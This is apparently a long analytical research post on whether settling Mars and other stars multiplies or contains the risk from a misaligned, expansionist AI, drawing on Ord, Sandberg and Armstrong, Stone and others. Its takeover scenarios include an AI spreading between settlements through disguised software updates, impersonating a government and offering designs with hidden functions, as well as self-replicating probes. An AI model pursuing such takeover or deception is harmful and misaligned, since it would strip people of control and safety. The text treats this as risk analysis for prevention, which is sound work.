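Partial correlation does not change this result much. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a case in which some of the copies always survive or perish together. By their formula, if five of ten settlements shared a single fate, the ten would give as much protection as six independent ones. Humanity would need more settlements, but the number required could still grow logarithmically.

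This holds only if the risk of losing every copy falls towards zero as the number of copies grows. A risk that can spread from any copy to all the others grows as copies are added. Sandberg and Armstrong accept that indefinite survival is impossible if the shared risk to all the copies never falls towards zero. They also expect that, beyond some point, more copies will bring no advantage because shared risks will far exceed the chance of separate accidents. Ord goes further with a model in which extra copies do harm.

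Humanity has some chance of surviving spreading catastrophes for ever only if N × g, summed over all centuries, is finite. Any constant g makes the total infinite, even with a single settlement. Ord says that humanity would have to reduce the risk by some constant fraction every century. That would be enough if the number of settlements stayed the same, but so would a slower fall, such as one in proportion to 1/t².

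Stone sets a stricter requirement in the comments on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. He tells St Jules that a galactic civilisation needs absolute security, like a coin that always lands on heads. That would suffice, but it isn't necessary, because the risk only has to fall fast enough and never has to reach zero.

That is much harder if the number of settlements is growing. Suppose ten settlements each begin with a g of 0.1%, and g falls by 10% every century. If the number of settlements stays at ten, the chance that a spreading catastrophe ever happens is about 10%. If it grows by 10% a century, the chance is about 63%. If it grows by 12% a century, settlements multiply faster than they become safe, and a spreading catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

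No civilisation could keep up steady percentage growth for ever. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that nothing can expand faster than light, so the number of copies can grow no faster than the cube of time. At that rate, g would have to fall faster than 1/t⁴, whereas with logarithmic growth 1/t² would be enough. A civilisation that cared only about lasting as long as possible would therefore add settlements very slowly, while one that wanted to fill the galaxy quickly would need much faster progress on safety.

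Even if humanity aimed only to survive for a very long time, g would have to be very low. To keep the total risk at about 10% over a billion years, a thousand settlements would need an average g of about one in 100 billion per century.

### What the model leaves out

Ord gives every planet the same risks, but real settlements would differ. A thousand settlements, each with a g of one in a million, have a combined risk of about 0.1% a century. If one of them were careless and had a g of 1%, the combined risk would be about 1.1%. Making that settlement as safe as the others would reduce the risk far more than closing a hundred careful ones. A new settlement that was much safer than the existing ones would add hardly any risk.

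Each settlement's risks would also change over time. A young colony would probably be fragile, so its p would be high and it would make a poor backup. It would also have too little industry to build a superintelligence, so its g would be close to zero. As it grew, it would become a better backup, but it would also become more likely to build a misaligned AI.

Restoring lost settlements might be dangerous. Sandberg and Armstrong note that errors in the system that finds and replaces lost copies can threaten every copy. For settlements, that system would include ships, shared software and regular contact, and an AI might spread through the same channels. Settlements that cut themselves off would be safer from each other's AIs but less able to help each other recover.

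The formulas also assume that no settlement survives a catastrophe that spreads. If an AI sometimes failed to take over the other settlements, the survivors would be a backup against AI too, and adding settlements might reduce the risk again. The safest number of settlements is also not necessarily the best, since people who value a larger civilisation might accept some extra risk to have it.

Both parts of Ord's formula depend on the settlements failing independently. If they don't, the two parts are wrong in opposite directions. The first part, p^N, is too low when one cause can strike several settlements, as war or disease might. Downer describes how volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean in June 1982. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault.

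When a catastrophe can spread from one settlement to the others, a shared cause of failure can make humanity safer. If every settlement runs a copy of the same AI, for example, failures tend to happen together, so there are fewer separate occasions for disaster.

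## Whether each settlement would have an AI transition of its own

In the formula 1 − (1 − q)^N, N should be the number of separate chances of disaster rather than the number of settlements, which could be far larger. Settlements that run the same AI tend to fail together, and settlers who bring a finished superintelligence from Earth might never go through an AI transition. N depends mostly on whether people build superintelligence before they settle other worlds and, if they don't, on whether settlers copy somebody else's AI or build their own.

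### Superintelligence before settlement

If Earth builds a misaligned, expansionist AI before anybody leaves, humanity loses everything, and space settlement plays no part in the loss. If Earth's AI is safe, settlers can take it with them to Mars. Either way, there is a single chance of disaster, with probability q, however many settlements follow.

Several groups on Earth could each build a superintelligence, so Earth might have more than one AI transition. People on Earth would face that risk even if nobody ever went to Mars, so it is not an argument against settlement.

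An AI that was safe on Earth might also fail elsewhere, because a fault could stay hidden until the AI met conditions it never faced on Earth, such as years without outside advice. Each settlement would be another place where such conditions might arise. In the sequel to his first post, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), Stone writes that if a computer running the same program governed every star system, the computers would all do roughly the same thing, so the chance of a galactic catastrophe would be very close to 0 or 1. That seems right if the copies face similar circumstances, but less so the more their circumstances differ.

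### Settlements that copy an AI

The settlements might instead exist before the AI does and get it from whoever builds it. A trained AI is mostly a very large file of numbers, called its weights, which anyone with enough computers can run. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so distance alone would hardly slow copying the file within the solar system.

Settlers would probably change the AI they copied. They would retrain it for local work, and some would remove restrictions they disliked. Copying alone adds few chances of disaster, but each settlement's changes could add more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original AI has a 1% chance of a fault that ruins everyone, and that each settlement's changes add a separate 0.1% chance of the same outcome. With a hundred settlements, the total risk is 10.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the changes.

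Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured how quickly AI capability spreads on Earth by comparing the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported that the open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

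Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even if the true lag is eight months, a lead in AI does not last long on Earth.

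Most of these open models are new AIs trained by rival developers, not copies of the closed ones, so each has its own chance of going wrong. Some developers train partly on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation, and their models might pick up some of its faults. But the four-month lag mainly shows how closely one attempt follows another. Thousands of people run the same AI only after a developer publishes its weights.

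The lag might be quite different in space, for several reasons. Rivals on Earth can buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire each other's staff, but a town on Mars could receive the weights by radio and still have no computers able to run them. The companies that publish weights today might stop long before superintelligence, either by choice or because a government forbids it. An AI that sped up its own developer's research could also leave rivals much further behind than they are now.

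Between stars, the speed of light alone would cause a longer delay. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so any copy of Earth's AI running at a settlement there would be at least four years old.

A longer delay might be safer for a settlement that copies Earth's AI. If it has to wait ten years for the AI, it has ten years of news about how that AI behaved. With a delay of four months, settlers would be copying an AI that nobody had used for long.

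### Settlements that build their own

Some settlements would have reasons to build their own AI even if they could copy one. A government on Mars might refuse an AI from Earth because it could not be sure which side the AI would take in a dispute. If Earth's developers kept their methods secret, Martian engineers would have to repeat the work with fewer people and less information. A colony that revolted against Earth might also remove Earth's AI and build a replacement.

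Rendall hopes that some settlements would protect themselves by cutting off contact, but doing so has the same drawback. A settlement that accepted no outside software would be harder for Earth's AI to take over, but if it ever wanted a superintelligence, it would have to develop one without help.

In a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone recalls Deudney arguing that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the point of no return, because its culture would drift from Earth's and Earth could not control its actions. In the 2026 sequel, Stone calls this divergence. He thinks a galactic catastrophe becomes inevitable when many powerful actors diverge, and that a lack of divergence is one of the strongest arguments against his thesis. If every advanced civilisation eventually discovers the same moral truths, few would do anything that might destroy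 the galaxy. He adds that similar AI systems or shared incentives might have a similar effect, and that civilisations would only have to agree on this one question.

Agreement of that kind would do much more to prevent deliberate destruction than accidents, because a hundred settlements with the same excellent values could each still build a misaligned AI by mistake.

Even settlements that never communicated would not be fully independent, because they would start from the same textbooks and similar computer designs. A mistake in what they inherited could ruin all of them. If each settlement has only one transition, the number of separate chances for a transition to go wrong is therefore at most the number of settlements. The table compares the three orders of events for a hundred settlements, using an invented risk of 1% for each full attempt and 0.1% for each set of changes to a copied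 AI.

| What happens | Separate chances | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers carry a superintelligence from Earth | 1 | 1% |
| Settlers copy one AI and change it | 1 full chance and 100 small ones | 10.4% |
| Every settlement builds its own | up to 100 | up to 63% |

### Which is likely to come first

People who expect advanced AI soon moved their forecasts even closer in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later update from AI Futures Project shortened the timelines slightly more. An automated coder is well short of superintelligence, though it would presumably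 speed up the work of building one. People who expect slower progress think AI able to do nearly all human work is decades away, with guesses ranging from around the middle of the century to long after it.

Settlement, at least beyond the solar system, seems likely to come later than the AI either camp expects. For interstellar travel, Stone cited a forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The median was 2248, with a 25% chance by 2116 and a 25% chance of no mission before 2500. Metaculus' *When will a crewed spacecraft enter interstellar space for the first time* (2018), which appears to be the same question, later had an estimate of 2226 from 143 forecasters. That 22-year change is small compared with the forecast's range of centuries. Entering interstellar space is also much easier than settling another star system, since the Voyager 1 probe did it in 2012.

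The people who think most about interstellar travel are hardly more optimistic. According to Centauri Dreams' *To the Stars with Human Crews* (2024), their estimates of when human missions will happen range from "at least a century" away to never. The article's author leans towards "never", though he suspects that a few hardy adventurers will somehow manage it. He doubts that such journeys will ever be common.

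So even someone who doesn't expect superintelligence until 2100 would expect it more than a century before the first crew leaves for the stars. This matters a lot for Stone's argument, which is about a galaxy full of independent star systems.

Mars is less clear. Metaculus users gave only a 1% chance that a government agency would begin a crewed mission beyond the Earth and the Moon before 2030. Mantic's *Will there be a crewed mission to Mars before 2040* copies prediction-market figures that put the chance of a person walking on Mars before 2040 at 51%. Those figures deserve little trust because they also made a landing before 2038 more likely than one before 2039, which is impossible. Building a town that can make its own computer chips would also take far more than a landing. In *JordanStone's Quick takes*, Stone mentioned SpaceX's plan for a self-sustaining Martian civilisation by 2033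 but added "lol" to the date, apparently as a sign of doubt.

If the fast camp is right, superintelligence will almost certainly arrive before any such town. If superintelligence takes until 2100, Mars could have a self-governing city first, and that city could copy or build an AI of its own. But very capable AI would probably make space settlement much faster, so in most futures with large settlements this century, somebody already has advanced AI. A commenter called Sharmake makes a similar argument to Stone, that it is much easier to develop AI good enough to settle space than for humans to settle it alone.

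### Whether there would be time to prepare

Replying to Stone, Finnveden says that interstellar settlement is so slow and difficult that humanity will probably have very smart AIs first, with plenty of time for them to work out good solutions. He adds the condition "If we solve alignment". If alignment isn't solved, having smart AIs early would not help, because the AIs would be the danger.

Stone answered that he hoped Finnveden was right but could imagine people acting too hastily. AI might speed up technology without making anyone wiser, and somebody might send out many ships before there was a plan for governing the places they reached. He thought a single mission whose descendants kept travelling from star to star would almost inevitably lead to a galactic civilisation, and everyone else would then have to catch up.

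In the post, Stone says that humanity could quite easily launch a mission to settle the whole reachable universe. He cites Armstrong and Sandberg, who had in mind a launch powered by about six hours of the Sun's entire output. People would probably need very capable AI to build that sort of industry, so a mission on this scale is unlikely to leave before superintelligence arrives. The more serious version of Stone's worry seems to be that it might leave soon afterwards, before anybody had used the AI to think carefully about what should happen next.

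A mission that left with present technology would be less of a problem, since later ships could overtake it. Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026) discusses sending a first payload to another star at about the speed of the Voyager probes. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would take around 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. If a ship left today at that speed, and another followed 200 years later at a tenth of the speed of light, the second would catch the first in about six weeks.

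Stone accepts this point. He also expects that the first settlers of another star system would not hurry to move on, so a later expedition with advanced AI could probably reach them and invite them to join a common system of government. He is uneasy about the idea, partly because the settlers might refuse and might be able to defend themselves for a while. How easily such ships could be delayed depends on policy.

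On balance, Finnveden's argument about interstellar settlement is the more convincing one. It is less convincing if advanced AI makes expansion possible within a few years, because there would then be "plenty of time" only if people chose to wait.

### Second transitions

The strong claim holds for settlers who bring a safe superintelligence with them only if they can later build, or turn into, something dangerous. Dissidents in such a settlement would struggle to build a rival AI in secret, because they would need many chips and a lot of electricity, and would have to hide all of it from an AI much smarter than they were.

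Rogue groups might do better by leaving their civilisation, though Sharmake expects AI to progress so fast that they would have very little time to escape its control. That is plausible for the first few decades but less reassuring over thousands of years, because a group might need only one careless settlement willing to sell it a ship.

Dissidents could also become the majority. Suppose the founders of a settlement have an AI that reliably does what the inhabitants want. Three hundred years later, the inhabitants want a different AI, perhaps because their religion has changed or because they think the old one is too cautious. The AI might warn them, but if it does what they want, it will help them build the replacement. An AI that kept to the founders' values could refuse, but then nobody could correct any mistakes the founders had made. So making the first transition permanent would give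 later generations less control.

Competition might also make a settlement's values drift towards expansion. Aviel Parrack, in a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about unrestrained competition between civilisations. A society that spends part of its resources on art and "beautiful space cathedrals" will grow more slowly than one that spends everything on growth, and in the long run the faster-growing society may overpower it. A settlement with a perfectly aligned AI could therefore come under pressure to give it more aggressive goals. The AI would then threaten neighbouring settlements even though it did exactly what its makers asked.

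These possibilities would turn a one-off risk back into a recurring one, like g in Ord's model. Suppose that a hundred settlements all start with a safe AI, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of a second transition that ends in disaster for everyone. The total risk is about 1% in the first century and about 63% over a hundred centuries. Carrying a safe AI from Earth would spare each settlement its first transition, but over a long enough time, later transitions might pose more of the danger.

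### When nobody knows how dangerous AI is

St Jules objects that Stone treats events as more independent than they are. This objection applies even if every settlement builds its own AI in complete isolation, because alignment would probably be about as hard for one settlement as for another.

As an illustration, suppose q is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. A single settlement then has a 1% risk of failing, the same as if q were known to be 1%. For a hundred settlements, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, if q is 2%, and zero if q is 0. Since the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is the average, about 43%.

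| Settlements | Total risk if q is known to be 1% | Total risk if q is equally likely to be 0 or 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | just under 50% |

The total risk never exceeds 50%, because there is a 50% chance that no settlement can ever fail. The correction barely changes the risk for ten settlements but halves it for a thousand.

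Stone's 2026 sequel implies a similar ceiling. He puts the chance that galactic catastrophes are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day. If that estimate is right, the risk from such catastrophes could not exceed that range, however many star systems were settled. The estimate covers other dangers besides AI, so the ceiling for AI alone could be lower.

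But the total risk has a ceiling only if q could be zero. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which also averages 1%. The total risk is then about 47% with a hundred settlements, 82% with a thousand and almost 100% with ten thousand. People who can easily imagine alignment succeeding may still doubt that any method would work every time. If they are right, shared uncertainty only slows the rise in risk.

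In St Jules's view, each safe transition is also evidence about the next. If q, the risk at each settlement, were initially equally likely to be 0 or 2%, then a hundred safe transitions would raise the chance that it is 0 to 88% and lower the risk at the next settlement from 1% to about 0.23%. This may overstate the fall in risk, since only survivors could look at the record.

Stone replied that a galactic civilisation would need to know whether its coin lands on heads always or only 99.9999999% of the time, and he isn't sure how it could find out. He is right to worry about a galaxy of 100 billion star systems. If every system had its own transition, a q of one in a billion would make a failure practically certain, and no feasible test could distinguish that q from zero. But with a thousand settlements, the same q would give a total risk of only one in a million, so there would be no need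 to distinguish it from zero.

### Learning from earlier transitions

The formula also assumes that the hundredth settlement is as likely to fail as the first. If settlements share what they learn, later ones should do better. Suppose that the first AI transition has a 10% chance of disaster and that the chance halves with each later transition, so that the second has 5%, the third 2.5% and so on. These are invented numbers too. The chance that all of them go well is

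0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

which never falls below about 0.81. The total risk is 14.5% after two transitions, 18.2% after five and about 18.7% after ten, and it stays there however many follow. Without any learning, ten transitions at 10% would carry a total risk of 65%. More than half of the 18.7% comes from the first transition, which on most forecasts will happen on Earth whether or not anyone settles space.

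Halving the risk at every transition is fast progress. If the risk fell more slowly, to a half of its starting value at the second transition, a third at the third and a quarter at the fourth, the total risk would be about 41% after a hundred transitions and 53% after a thousand. It would keep rising towards 100%, but slowly, reaching only about 76% after a million transitions.

Settlements can learn from each other's AI transitions only if the transitions happen one after another. If ten settlements went through theirs in the same year, each would face the full 10% risk, and there would be a 65% chance that at least one built a misaligned AI. The four-month lags between developers on Earth are a bad sign, since that is little time to learn from somebody else's AI. A race between settlements would make this problem worse.

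If a misaligned, expansionist AI always takes every settlement, nobody can study a failure, so people could learn only from successes and near misses. They would also have to be willing to tell each other about the near misses. Rivals who kept their AI work secret would learn the least, and they are also the most likely to build their own AI.

### One AI everywhere

Giving every settlement the same AI would reduce the number of separate chances for a misaligned one, without relying on anyone to learn. OscarD, a commenter on Stone's first post, saw this as a natural way to avoid the argument's conclusion, since the argument needs the risks from different star systems to be roughly independent. But he worried that it would reduce liberty and the variety of ways in which people might flourish. In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone suggests that a central location could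 send out updates to keep all the AIs alike, but warns that this location would be a dangerous single point of failure, since an enemy who corrupted one update could corrupt every settlement.

A shared AI would also remove some of the protection that settlement was meant to provide. A misaligned AI might wreck its own settlement but never leave it. If three settlements have different AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of failing this way, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. If they share an AI and would all fail together, the chance is 10%.

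Whether uniformity is safer therefore depends on how many settlements there are. Suppose that any newly designed AI has a 10% chance of a fault that destroys only the settlements running it, and a further 1% chance of being misaligned and expansionist. If every settlement runs the same AI, the risk of losing them all is 11%, however many there are. If each runs a different AI, that risk is about 3% for three settlements, passes 11% at twelve and reaches 63% at a hundred. On these invented numbers, different AIs would be safer for a few settlements, but a shared AI would be safer for a large civilisation.

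## Whether one failure would reach every other settlement

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that a misaligned, expansionist AI takes every other settlement once it holds one, but a real AI might fail. Let s be the chance that such an AI, holding one settlement, takes a given other one. The most careless settlement can doom all the others if s is close to 1, whereas only that settlement is lost if s is close to 0.

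Nobody seems to have estimated s for human settlements. Most writing on the question is about messages from aliens or wars between galaxies, so applying it to a few towns in the solar system takes some care.

### Signals

An AI that had taken over Earth could send a radio message to Mars in minutes, using few resources. But as Rendall points out in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a message needs recipients as well as a sender. It would have no effect unless somebody on Mars ran it on a computer or believed what it said.

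*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Hippke, 2018) examines the same danger in messages from aliens. Hippke argues that people can never be certain they have made a message safe if it is so complex that they need computers to display and understand it. He also argues that hostile aliens would need fewer resources to send a malicious message than to send battleships. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the recommendation that cautious receivers destroy complex messages on arrival.

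Human settlers would probably be easier targets than strangers. The AI would know their languages and software, and it could pose as the government it had replaced. If settlements exchanged software updates every day, an extra one from the AI would attract no attention. The AI could also bargain openly, for instance by offering the design of a medical machine with undisclosed functions.

Settlers might ask an AI of their own to read everything first. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) considers a similar case, in which the AI aboard a human probe meets a more intelligent alien AI. The paper argues that nobody could prove in general that such an encounter would be safe.

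Both arguments are about certainty, and a lack of certainty doesn't make s high. A settlement could accept only short messages in plain text and never run anything it received. People who depended on news and designs from elsewhere would lose a lot, and one person breaking the rule might be enough to ruin the settlement. But if everyone followed it, an AI that could only send signals would be unlikely to take over the settlement.

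### Self-replicating probes

A self-replicating probe needs no cooperation from the people it attacks, but it must survive the journey, slow down, find metals and a source of energy, and copy all its own parts, including the electronics. It must also avoid discovery until there are enough copies to win.

Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) quotes the engineer Alex Ellery, who thinks self-replicating probes are feasible. His group has 3D-printed electric motors, and he says suitable materials should be available in every star system. One reader replied that nobody knows whether a real probe could survive interstellar travel, or keep copying itself without the copies getting worse. The doubt about survival matters much less for a trip from Earth to the asteroid belt.

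A shortage of material probably wouldn't stop the probes. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), a star system offers far more resources than a probe needs to reproduce. Defenders would have to find the probes early, because if every probe copied itself once a year, one probe would become 32 in five years and about a million in twenty.

Finnveden doubts that replicators could end an advanced civilisation, because it could watch for any weapons the replicators were building and destroy them in time. Stone partly agrees. His 2026 sequel calls self-replicating spacecraft potentially easy to defend against, unless somebody releases them in uninhabited space, where they can grow in power. Most of the solar system is uninhabited, so a settlement that guarded only its own planet could miss a factory growing for decades inside an asteroid.

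In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping calculates how far such machines could spread from galaxy to galaxy, replicating as they went, if nothing stopped them. Centauri Dreams reports that at a tenth of the speed of light, one launch for every 240,000 galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Kipping left out resistance to keep the model simple, so the model doesn't show whether anyone could stop the machines. He mentions an earlier suggestion by Carl Sagan and William Newman that some civilisations might build machines to hunt replicating probes.

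### Offence and defence

In his first post, Stone expected attackers to win at the limits of technology. By the 2026 sequel, he thought basic physics would instead give defenders the advantage, although its size was hard to estimate. Finnveden, replying to the first post, put the chance that space warfare favours the attacker below 50%. He argued that to destroy something far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a very small target, with a narrow laser beam or a well-aimed rock, and that defenders can make the attacker miss by moving the target unpredictably. He admitted that this was only one argument and that he wasn't very confident.

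The AI researcher Beren Millidge has worked out the argument in more detail, for a war between two neighbouring galaxies with equal resources and the best technology physics allows. Rob Wiblin explains Millidge's reasoning in a video recorded in March 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. A laser gives no warning, because nothing can outrun its light. But an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy sees our galaxy as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could still hit a planet, whose orbit is predictable, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that had changed course at random.

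A projectile can carry sensors and steer towards a moving habitat, but one travelling at 90% of the speed of light would give defenders who saw the launch about a quarter of a million years of warning. A small push from a laser will make it miss, and the push takes far less energy than the launch did. Invasion ships are the worst option, because braking makes them visible for thousands of years and they arrive with no industry of their own to fight a galaxy that has plenty. The attacker's best hope is to slip a few replicating probes past the defences and build up forces from inside.

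Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would almost always survive, and that a rational attacker would spend more on the war than it could gain. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of the physics, finds mistakes in several steps but concedes that the conclusion may still hold.

The conclusion has exceptions. A civilisation that hated its neighbour might attack even if it lost more than it gained, and one that struck early could do enormous damage to a neighbour that had not prepared. To prepare, a civilisation would have to leave its fixed homes for billions of scattered, moving habitats and place sensors and lasers throughout the galaxy. Wiblin says that people are as vulnerable as they could be as long as they live on a few bodies with predictable positions, such as Earth and Mars.

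Short distances also help the attacker. A laser near Earth would aim at Mars using information 6 to 44 minutes out of date. A habitat near Mars that could accelerate at a thousandth of Earth's gravity could move about 34 kilometres in 44 minutes, but only about 600 metres in six. A large habitat would therefore be safe when the planets were far apart but in danger when they were close, and a town on the surface could not dodge at any distance.

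Defenders would have more time between stars, but how much depends on the speed of the attack. A projectile from the nearest star would give them 38 years of warning at a tenth of the speed of light, but less than six months at nine tenths. Unpredictable movement can help attackers too. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) notes that a ship travelling very close to the speed of light arrives just behind its own signals, so defenders must predict its path to destroy it, and it can swerve. They might still stop it by scattering debris in its way.

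In the comments on *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a commenter called Jordan, apparently Jordan Stone, thought that no planet would see a laser attack coming, which would favour striking first. Another commenter replied that defenders could see a nearby laser arrive, and that a distant one would need a huge lens, which they could also see. This commenter cited an estimate that a laser must be within about one light second, less than the distance to the Moon, to work against a target that can react.

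Experience on Earth gives a little support to the defence. Rendall says that scholars of international relations disagree about whether a balance between offence and defence can be identified, but that most of those who find the idea useful think it favours defenders. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, argues that governments are wrong to assume that attackers have the advantage in Earth orbit, and that this assumption fuels an arms race. But *Colder Wars*, an essay on gwern.net, claims that the threat of retaliation will not keep the peace in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. If so, even settlements with well-behaved AIs might attack each other out of fear.

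Finnveden and Millidge seem to have the better argument about distant, mature civilisations, but their reasons are much weaker for the first few settlements around the Sun, which would be close together and mostly stuck on planets.

### Defenders with and without superintelligence

The dispute over offence and defence is about what happens when the two sides have similar resources. That condition wouldn't hold between a settlement without superintelligence and an AI that had another planet's industry and could out-think everyone in the settlement. Even if defence took a tenth of the resources that attack did, people who couldn't design the defences or notice tampering would gain little. For such a settlement, s is probably close to 1 if the AI wants to take it.

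If the defenders have an aligned superintelligence, the outcome is much less certain. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether aligned AI could protect people from a hostile AI capable of taking over the world. It recommends several layers of defence, so that an attack that gets through one may fail at another. It concludes that the balance remains uncertain, so the threat could persist even after someone solves alignment.

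Whether one failure would reach every other settlement depends a good deal on who gets superintelligence first. If ninety-nine settlements already had safe superintelligences when the hundredth built a misaligned one, the misaligned AI would start with about 1% of the industry and face opponents that had prepared for years. If Earth built a misaligned one before anyone else had a superintelligence, that AI would have nearly all the industry, and only distance would protect the settlers.

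Aligned AIs might also waste a lead. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that they would probably answer to companies, armies or governments, which might have no interest in space or no authority to settle it. A hostile AI would not be restricted in this way. If it built factories across the asteroid belt while the defenders stayed on Earth, it could end up with far more resources than they had, and a defensive advantage would make up for only a limited gap.

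### Settlements that cut off contact

In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall hopes that even if most settlements fell, a few would be out of reach. He expects some people to leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, and some specifically to keep humanity alive. Many of these groups would isolate themselves and work hard to block messages from other planets. He concedes that a superintelligence might be extremely clever at tricking them into listening, and that even totalitarian states never stopped everyone from hearing foreign radio. But he thinks some groups would succeed in blocking the messages, especially with help from superintelligences of their own.

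He needs only a minority of the isolated settlements to survive. If three settlements each had an independent 30% chance of surviving, at least one would survive about 66% of the time. These numbers are invented, and independence is doubtful because an AI that found a way into one settlement could try the same way into the others.

One commenter objected that isolation is no defence against physical attack. An automated killer probe is far easier to send over a long distance than a human colony, so an AI that wanted to hunt people down could do so even if they had no receiver. Rendall replied that an AI would need strange motives to go after hermits elsewhere in the solar system, and that it would have to project force across a huge distance while the hermits could watch for its probes.

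The commenter was not persuaded on either point. Spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and people on other planets would be easier to kill than people on Earth because they would depend on fragile habitats. As for motive, the commenter argued that if an AI would attack the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean, because it wanted all available resources for computing power, it would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto.

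The commenter has the stronger argument about expansionist AI, because an AI that seeks resources everywhere can destroy hermits without caring about them. But the commenter also made a fair point in Rendall's favour, that many misaligned AIs might not want to track down small groups of survivors.

Rendall also suggests that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology, or by losing it in a disaster and returning to Neolithic conditions. Another commenter doubted that anyone could live on another planet without technology at least as good as today's. On Mars, people who lost their machines would soon have no air, so this would be possible only on a planet much like Earth. Rendall accepts that a settlement without modern technology could not defend itself.

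Isolation would still reduce s. If an AI had a 50% chance of taking a settlement by signal and an independent 10% chance of taking it by force, a settlement that listens would face a total risk of 55%, and one that blocks every signal would face 10%. But an isolated settlement would miss any warning from its neighbours and would have to build its defences without help.

### How far a failure would spread

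A simple model shows how the damage depends on s. An AI that holds one settlement threatens four others and takes each with a chance of s. Every settlement it takes lets it threaten four new ones. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and they use the same model for epidemics. Each lost settlement leads on average to the loss of 4s more, so the average total, including the first, is

1 + 4s + (4s)² + (4s)³ + … = 1 / (1 − 4s)

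as long as 4s is less than 1. With s at 0.2, a failure costs five settlements on average, and it always stops eventually.

Above s = 0.25, each lost settlement leads to more than one further loss on average, and the spread may never stop. Let e be the chance that it does stop. That happens only if each of the four targets either holds out, or falls and the spread from there also stops. So

e = (1 − s + s × e)^4

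With s at 0.3, the solution is about 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance that the failure spreads without limit.

| Chance of taking each of four others (s) | Average number of settlements lost | Chance of spreading without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0% |
| 0.24 | 25 | 0% |
| 0.3 | no finite average | 40% |
| 0.5 | no finite average | 91% |

Near the threshold, a slightly better defence makes a very large difference. But one way an AI can raise s is by attacking repeatedly. If a single attack has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26% after six independent attacks, which is already above the threshold, and 64% after twenty. Defenders also learn from failed attacks, which might make later ones less likely to work, but the AI learns from them too.

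Each conquest also gives the AI more factories and more knowledge of how people defend themselves. If every attack had a 20% chance of success and the failure took five settlements on average, raising the chance to 30% for attacks from captured settlements would give the failure a 28% chance of spreading without limit. The AI could also concentrate its forces. After taking five of ten equal settlements, it would have five times the resources of any one survivor, though the survivors could match it by fighting together.

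The limit of four targets suits settlements around different stars, where an AI might reach only its neighbours. Within the solar system, an AI could probably reach every settlement. In the next table, every lost settlement threatens all the others, s is fixed at 10%, and each result is independent.

| Settlements | Chance that one failure takes them all |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 50 | about 75% |
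| 100 | 99.7% |

At first, extra settlements make total loss less likely, because the AI has more places to conquer and usually fails before it gets far. With fifty or a hundred settlements, the AI almost always takes several at the start, and each survivor then faces attacks from dozens of places. These figures probably overstate the danger for large numbers of settlements, because the outcomes of the attacks would not be independent. If every settlement had the same defences, and they worked either everywhere or nowhere, the chance of losing all the settlements would be 10% however many there were.

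Strong defence can therefore keep a catastrophe local, although the AI would still occupy whatever it had taken. With ten settlements, a q of 1% and certain spread, the risk of losing everyone is 9.6%. If s is 10%, that risk falls below 0.1%, and having ten settlements again gives good protection. A hundred settlements within reach of each other would need much better defences, with s at about 0.5%, to keep the average loss from one failure to about two settlements.

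## Whether settlements could coordinate to prevent it

Defences matter only once somebody has built a misaligned, expansionist AI. Settlements would be safer if nobody built one, but that would require every settlement to be careful, including the poorest and most ambitious.

### Paying for a neighbour's safety

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine of ten settlements each have a 0.1% chance of building a misaligned, expanding AI, that the tenth has a 5% chance, and that any such AI would take over all ten. The total risk is about 5.9%. If one of the careful settlements halves its own risk, the total falls by less than 0.05 percentage points. If it helps the careless settlement halve its risk, the total falls by about 2.5 points, roughly fifty times as much. Helping the careless settlement is therefore the better use of its money unless halving that settlement's risk costs more than about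 fifty times as much as halving its own.

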